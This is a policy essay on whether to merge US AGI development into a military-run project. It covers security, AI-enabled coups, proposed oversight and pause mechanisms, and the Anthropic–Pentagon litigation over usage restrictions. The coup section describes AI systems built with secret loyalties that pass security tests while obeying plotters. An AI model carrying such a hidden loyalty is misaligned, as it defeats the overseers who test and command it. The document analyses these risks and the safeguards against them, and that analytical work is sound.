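The government can help with security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. But the government can help without being in charge, and its security record is mixed. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. Like model weights, these tools were files that a thief could copy. Other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

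*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, considers how merging Western projects would affect security. A merged project would have fewer separate systems to defend, but it may have just as many staff and buildings. It would also attract heavier attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Suppose three firms each have an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 27%, while a merged project with the same defences would start at 10%. If foreign spies concentrated on the merged project and pushed its risk above 27%, the merger would have made theft more likely, and the stolen model would be better.

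Strict vetting would also exclude many talented researchers, because top-secret clearances normally require American citizenship. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. The government could make exceptions, as the Manhattan Project did for many European scientists, but one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. A civilian project with the same clearance rules would lose the same people.

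The armed forces have run some dangerous technology very safely. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy began to demand recorded proof that every part that keeps out the sea met its standards. It has never lost a submarine that passed. In 2007, however, an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, and nobody noticed the warheads were missing for about 36 hours. A strict procedure that was not relaxed to meet schedules protected the submarines, and a civilian agency could adopt one too. Naval engineers also understand water pressure far better than anyone understands a neural network.

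Competition between firms has some safety benefits that a merger would end. Forethought notes that firms have reasons to examine one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Forethought is unsure whether these incentives outweigh the pressure to rush.

A merger might speed up American development at first. Three equal firms that pooled their chips would each have three times as much compute. Astral Codex Ten's rule is that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, so the merger would bring a one-time gain of roughly six to eleven months. Bureaucracy, the loss of competing ideas and the need to keep serving existing customers would reduce that gain. China might also merge its projects, and then the American lead might not grow at all.

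Secrecy would matter most when something went wrong. The public learned the dates in the Medicare case from government emails whose release a senator had forced. If the agent had belonged to a secret military project, a warning to Australia might have revealed what the project could do, so officials would have had a reason to delay the warning even longer than OpenAI did. California's incident-reporting law would probably not apply to a federal project. Inspectors and congressional committees could still investigate, but they would have to keep much of what they found secret.

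In response to worries about civilian benefits, Aschenbrenner says they would follow once the dangerous period was over. Boeing, for example, built bombers for the Air Force and then used the technology for its 707 airliner. The Global Positioning System is a less encouraging example. Civilians could use it long before May 2000, but until then the American military deliberately made their signals less accurate. People also already depend on frontier AI, so a military project might take away something they have.

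### Who could refuse an illegal order?

Forethought's best guess is that merging Western AI development into one project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would work more closely with the White House than several firms could, since they would have to share one president's attention.

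Forethought stresses that all this is very uncertain. It puts the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power to end racing between American firms. Forethought doubts that this trade-off would work, because regulation could reduce that racing anyway and a merger would probably make the race with China worse.

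Aschenbrenner answers that the American military already has the means to seize power, but laws and loyal officers prevent it from doing so. He also argues that the country would not be safer if many companies had their own nuclear arsenals.

That answer relies on people who can say no, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, also published by Forethought, argue that advanced AI could remove them. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

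- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- A project's leaders build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and still take orders from the plotters.
- A few officials keep the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

Forethought's summary of the report lists the leaders of AI projects, heads of state, and military officials as the most likely plotters. A military-run project would put all three in one chain of command.

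Private control carries some of the same danger. Aschenbrenner points out that once AI had replaced most of a company's employees, its chief executive would not need their cooperation for a coup. But a chief executive has no legal authority over the armed forces, and if several firms supplied the government, it would still have AI to use against him. A president who controlled the only frontier project would have both that authority and the technology.

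Having many developers also creates a danger. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that as hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos spread, smaller and smaller groups will be able to disrupt a country at a critical moment. That is a reason to restrict access to such abilities, which a regulator could do without merging the firms.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to forbid misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier AI with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A single national project could forbid misuse and check for secret loyalties, but it would leave the government with one supplier.

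No one has attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument rests only on a plausible mechanism. If that mechanism is real, it also makes loss of control more likely. A commenter on a LessWrong summary of *AI-enabled coups* notes that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power, and few people would be left to keep it in check.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. She announces four priorities but sets out only three. She says the project should keep measuring how hard it is to make powerful AI do what its makers intend. It should stay able to abandon the race if the evidence requires it. It should also plan from the start for what happens after AGI arrives, including how to use an advantage over other states without violence.

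Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features. The last column is a judgement about how each would fare in a secret project under military command.

| Feature | What it does | Under secrecy and military command |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Gets news of dangerous abilities to leaders quickly and protects staff who dissent | Fast reporting survives; dissent is harder |
| Pause protocols | Let any technician stop a training run | Could survive with firm backing from the top |
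| Board oversight | Gives civilian-led experts a veto over major steps | Survives only if the law protects it |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Checks the safety work and estimates the chance of catastrophe | Survives with cleared staff, but the public sees little |
| Geopolitics division | Follows rivals' progress and plans for crises | Survives easily, but may exaggerate the threat |
| Verification project | Develops ways to check international agreements | Survives best outside the secret project |
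| Automated research plan | Limits how far AI may speed up AI research | Survives on paper; outsiders cannot check it |

Secrecy does not prevent emergency reporting, and her model for it comes from the intelligence agencies. Since 1959 the United States has had a system called CRITIC for sending urgent warnings to the president. In its first year it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

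Dissent is more difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an independent panel to settle technical disputes and a representative to speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. In a small, closely monitored team, colleagues might still guess who had complained. An engineer the panel ignored could show classified evidence only to officials cleared to see it, and could go to prison for giving it to the press.

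On American aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck may stop flight operations. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would give junior technicians on a military AI project a similar power. To call a halt, a technician would tell one designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model so that it could not manipulate him. The technician might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. The first halt would be short because, as Hastings-Woodhouse concedes, a saboteur could abuse the power.

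The board is the hardest feature to combine with military command. Before the main stages of training and use, technical teams would have to make a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the next step is safe enough. They could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the board's membership rules partly from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members need Senate confirmation and cannot all come from one party. Unlike that body's advice, which the Energy Department can reject, the AI board's decisions would be binding.

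A general who believed China was about to overtake the United States would therefore need permission from civilian scientists to continue. Congress would have to write that rule into law, and a president might resist it as commander-in-chief. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to limit the conflict by leaving questions of strategy to others. She admits the line between strategic and technical questions is unclear, since fear of a rival affects how much technical risk people will accept.

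She would put the intelligence unit in the Defense Department but keep it apart from the teams building the AI, because those teams might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. The verification project could be based at an Energy Department laboratory, where it would need less secrecy and could work with foreign scientists. The plan for automated research would cap its pace. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

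One advantage of a single project is that it could set a threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American firm would overtake it. But Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more powerful than today's, so her rules would probably delay AGI. A government that had merged its AI firms to beat China would find it hard to accept that delay. Forethought likewise argues that stopping becomes politically harder as the story about winning gets stronger.

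### How China would read a military project

A rival cannot see what a frontier model is for, so it will judge the model's purpose by who runs the project. If American officers ran it, Chinese planners would have more reason to expect an attack and to consider the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AI's military potential to an insecure rival. If the leader put its military in charge, the rival would infer that the leader saw great military potential in AI.

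Beijing may already assume the worst, though. It knows that the Pentagon buys frontier models, and it may doubt the American distinction between a private firm and the state. Civilian ownership of the atomic bomb did not reassure Moscow. A merger might therefore alarm China more than whether civilians or the military led it, because China would see the United States gathering its chips and scientists for a single purpose.

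Military control could also close data centres to inspectors. The United States has volunteered to let international inspectors into its nuclear facilities, but it may exclude those with direct significance for national security. However, the New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. The inspectors mostly counted missiles, bombers and warheads, and did not need to learn how the weapons worked. An AI agreement that only limited the number of chips at each site might work at a military base too, but the armed forces would find it much harder to accept one that required inspectors to find out what the chips were doing.

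The best argument that a state project would help international cooperation is that it could carry out what the government had promised. One agency could list all its chips, stop a training run on an agreed date and be held responsible for any violation. Today, a president who promised China a pause would first have to get several competing companies to stop.

Governments can also bind companies by law. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspections partly because staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year, according to Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who wrote another chapter of the RAND collection. But inspections of American chemical plants began only in 2000, seven years after the United States signed. If AI moves as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, one accountable body would have an advantage over a slow law. That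 body could be civilian, which would give it less reason to keep inspectors out.

### Mixed designs

Some proposals try to combine central control of the most dangerous work with competition elsewhere. In one design that Forethought suggests, a national project would handle only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. It would share models slightly weaker than its best with private firms, which would adapt and sell them. In another, several firms would keep developing AI, but a central body would have to approve any attempt to train a much more capable model.

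The first design spreads the benefits but leaves the most powerful model with one organisation. The second keeps rival centres of power and still lets the government slow them all at the same time. Forethought also suggests stopping one firm from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. But each buyer would have to guard those weights, which would create more opportunities for theft.

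Other states could share control. Aschenbrenner wants a coalition of democracies whose members would check one another, modelled on the secret wartime pact between Churchill and Roosevelt. Congress ended the cooperation under that pact in 1946, so allies might want firmer guarantees. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project run by several governments, and one of its papers includes a draft treaty. Forethought calls the series work in progress and does not plan to continue most of it.

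The most familiar arrangement keeps development civilian and lets the armed forces build their own applications. Many weapons are already made this way, with private industry making the steel and engines and the military protecting the last few steps of production. With AI, the Pentagon could buy a commercial model, add secret data and run it on an isolated network. The government would not have to take over the industry, but supplier and buyer can disagree over permitted uses, as Anthropic and the Pentagon have.

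Vaynman and Volpe want to make the division between military and civilian AI visible to rivals. In a paper commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would mark military AI with digital watermarks, run it on special chips or separate networks, and make its decisions easier to explain than those of civilian systems. Auditors would check for these features. Countries that wanted the members' military AI would have to follow the same rules.

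Vaynman and Volpe see rockets as a hopeful precedent for telling military and civilian technology apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles much as they deployed space launchers. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos, while civilian launchers stayed above ground and used liquid fuel, so anyone with a satellite could distinguish them. The two governments made these choices for their own reasons, but the choices also made weapons easier to count.

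A military can do without a watermark more easily than a missile silo. The watermark identifies only the military systems that a government has chosen to mark, so an army that wanted to cheat could use an unmarked civilian model. Inspectors would have to examine civilian systems as well to catch it. That brings back what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" of arms control, where civilian and military uses are so alike that no one can check an agreement without exposing secrets. They expect regular audits and the threat of exclusion from the cartel to deter cheating. They also accept that their plan fails if the first state to build AGI gains a massive advantage, as Aschenbrenner predicts.

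The division between civilian and military AI is easier to maintain for some uses than for others. A missile with AI targeting is still recognizable as a missile, so inspectors could check it for the required features. Drones are harder to separate because armies can quickly adapt commercial ones, as the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh showed. For hacking, the division fails almost completely. Claude Mythos finds weaknesses in software whether its user wants to repair or exploit them, so the civilian product can already be used as a weapon, and there need not be a separate military version to mark.

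## Who decides how the military may use privately built AI?

When the Pentagon buys a commercial AI model, the contract usually limits what soldiers may do with it. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over whether a supplier may insist on such limits, and what the government may do to a supplier that insists. The history below comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists the undisputed facts.

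American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the armed forces some uses that it denied to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

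### What "all lawful uses" would allow

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include similar wording in every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

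Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The law on surveillance leaves a large gap. Police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but government agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it did this, and that its staff had searched the American part of the data five times in two and a half years. People have limited time for such searches, but an AI system could search the same data constantly and combine it with other records. Much of this might be lawful.

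No American law bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote for itself and revised in January 2023. It requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in an emergency. Some defensive systems, such as ships' automatic guns, are exempt from the review.

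Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who approve the development of autonomous weapons. He also negotiated with Anthropic. Under the wording he wanted, the Pentagon could have put Claude in such a weapon once he and a few colleagues had agreed.

### The break

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from its contracts. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct industry for national defence.

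Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him that power.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. A four-page memo by Michael gave the reasons, including that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

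The armed forces could not drop Claude immediately. They used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Two statutes, two results

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California. In September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it two to one.

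| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military code, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
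| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Lin read the 2010 law as aimed at covert attacks, which do not include a company's open argument over a contract. She found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and had conceded that the model was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings people cannot inspect. Lin also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and to a hearing before being penalized.

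The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, relied on the word "manipulate". In their view, Anthropic deliberately changes how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) says these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that this would happen during an operation. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that its motives did not matter under the 2018 law.

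Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive conduct, because it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports her warning that the majority's reading would let the government penalise any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith. Both readings are possible, since people can manipulate a tool without meaning harm, but Henderson's fits the rest of the list better.

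Both rulings can be right about their own statutes, but they are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Lin pointed to Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and to a memo in which Michael counted the company's statements to the press as part of the risk. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for years despite the company's campaigning on AI safety, and had broken with it only over the contract.

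Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's account, because he made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the terms. But the government later told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If that was the real fear, accepting the terms would not have removed it. The government probably had both motives. A desire to punish explains Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic much better than a security concern does.

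The evidence that Claude might fail in combat is also thin. In one incident, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The other main incident involved the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to press reports that Anthropic gave the court. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's use in that operation. Lin found only that an unnamed executive had questioned that use in a conversation with another contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

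Still, the Pentagon could not easily prove that Claude would never refuse an order. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to examine like ordinary hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That description is fair, but it applies equally to the models of the companies that replaced Anthropic.

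### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, both former national security advisers. All three held those posts under Democratic presidents, but the group also included people who had served in Republican administrations. The officials stressed that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and called this "the hallmark of pretext". MeriTalk reports that they also argued that companies cannot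 promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court, according to Foretek (2026) in Law360. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panels that had sided with the executive. The judges do not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

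For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October it was still unclear how far the ban reached in practice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needed to apply the ban broadly.

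Michael has not changed his position. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker quotes, he said Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and managing battles. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the court record, and RedState's account of the September ruling lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had allowed.

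### Who should have the last word?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Part of his complaint is reasonable, since Amodei does not answer to voters as a president does. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its restrictions. An officer who needed such an exception during a missile attack could not wait for a company to respond. If every supplier set its own rules, officers might also have to work out which rules applied to each program they used.

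But a supplier that refuses to sell a product for one purpose is not commanding an army. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs to stop American states from using them in executions. States that wanted to continue had to find other drugs or methods, but they kept the power to decide whether to execute anyone. The Pentagon could also look elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei it had many other suppliers. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

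The command argument is stronger for software the Pentagon does not buy directly. If a contractor builds Claude into a system for planning attacks, an officer may depend on Anthropic's decisions without knowing it. This is a good reason to let the Pentagon keep a model out of its contractors' military work, but it does not justify stopping a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounting.

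A supplier also knows things about its product that a buyer may not. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, so its warning about autonomous weapons deserved weight as engineering advice, regardless of its politics. Its objection to surveillance was more of a moral and political judgement, on which a company has no special authority, but people can generally refuse to sell their work for a purpose they think is wrong.

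Anthropic enforced its two restrictions through the contract. Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or technically block a forbidden use. Claude's training could still make it refuse some requests, which is a bigger practical problem for a soldier than a contract term. Thorough testing would reduce this risk, and the Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before use. Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery, so a refusal during an operation would come from the version the Pentagon had tested and approved.

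The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making biological weapons, and all of that training could count as "manipulation". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the government could also designate a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills. The government would still have to show that exclusion was necessary for national security, but the D.C. Circuit accepted its judgement on that fairly readily.

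It is less clear that the designation has discouraged safeguards. Anthropic defied the Pentagon and was still valued at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November. A small supplier that earns most of its money from defence contracts could hardly take the same risk. Companies may also drop a safeguard quietly during negotiations, leaving outsiders little evidence that the threat of designation had worked.

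### The contracts other developers signed

Other developers accepted the Pentagon's wording, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic and said its models would not conduct mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons or make other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval.

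The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than this summary suggests. It allows the models to be used for all lawful purposes, and prohibits them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 is one of those policies, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against deliberately using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

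OpenAI argues that its technical controls make up for the looser wording. It runs the models on cloud servers instead of installing them in weapons, keeps its own safety software in place and involves staff with security clearances. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just replaced his company, and outsiders cannot inspect the controls to see who is right.

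These controls may give OpenAI more practical influence than Anthropic had, because safety software on a live system can block a request, whereas Anthropic could not intervene once it had delivered Claude Gov. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", OpenAI might therefore be an even clearer supply chain risk if it had a dispute with the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

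Elon Musk's xAI also accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work, and Google reportedly did the same in April 2026. Google's contract reportedly states that its AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or control autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operations, so the company would have little power to enforce these limits.

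With several suppliers available, one company's refusal cannot stop the Pentagon from using AI in a particular way. It can delay the Pentagon, deny it a better model or draw public attention to the issue. Refusals would prevent the use only if every capable developer refused and the Pentagon could not do the job with a model whose weights anyone can download.

### What Congress could settle

A statute could bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including one it built itself. Congress could require a person to approve each lethal attack, with an exception for defences against incoming missiles, or it could allow autonomous weapons but set the tests they must pass. The understanding on human involvement that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit is not binding under American law. So far Congress has mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must tell Congress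 about changes to Directive 3000.09 and report on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

Congress could require a court order before an agency uses AI to search purchased data about Americans. This would address Amodei's objection more directly than Anthropic's contract did, because the Pentagon could not avoid the rule by switching suppliers. Courts can decide whether a particular search violates the Constitution, but they cannot write general rules for buying data.

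Congress could also amend the 2018 law to distinguish unsuitable suppliers from hostile ones. The Pentagon could then exclude a model from military work because its restrictions were impractical, without treating its maker as a potential saboteur. Companies might find it easier to state their limits openly if the worst outcome was losing the contract. Congress also needs to clarify the Defense Production Act, since nobody has tested in court whether it lets a president force a developer to remove safeguards.

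Legislation has its own weaknesses. Military secrecy could hide violations, and a president might invoke the commander-in-chief power to resist the limits. Congress might also decide to allow the uses that Anthropic refused. That would give those uses a clearer democratic mandate than a directive the Pentagon wrote for itself. Anthropic could still decline to supply its AI for them unless Congress also passed a law compelling it to.
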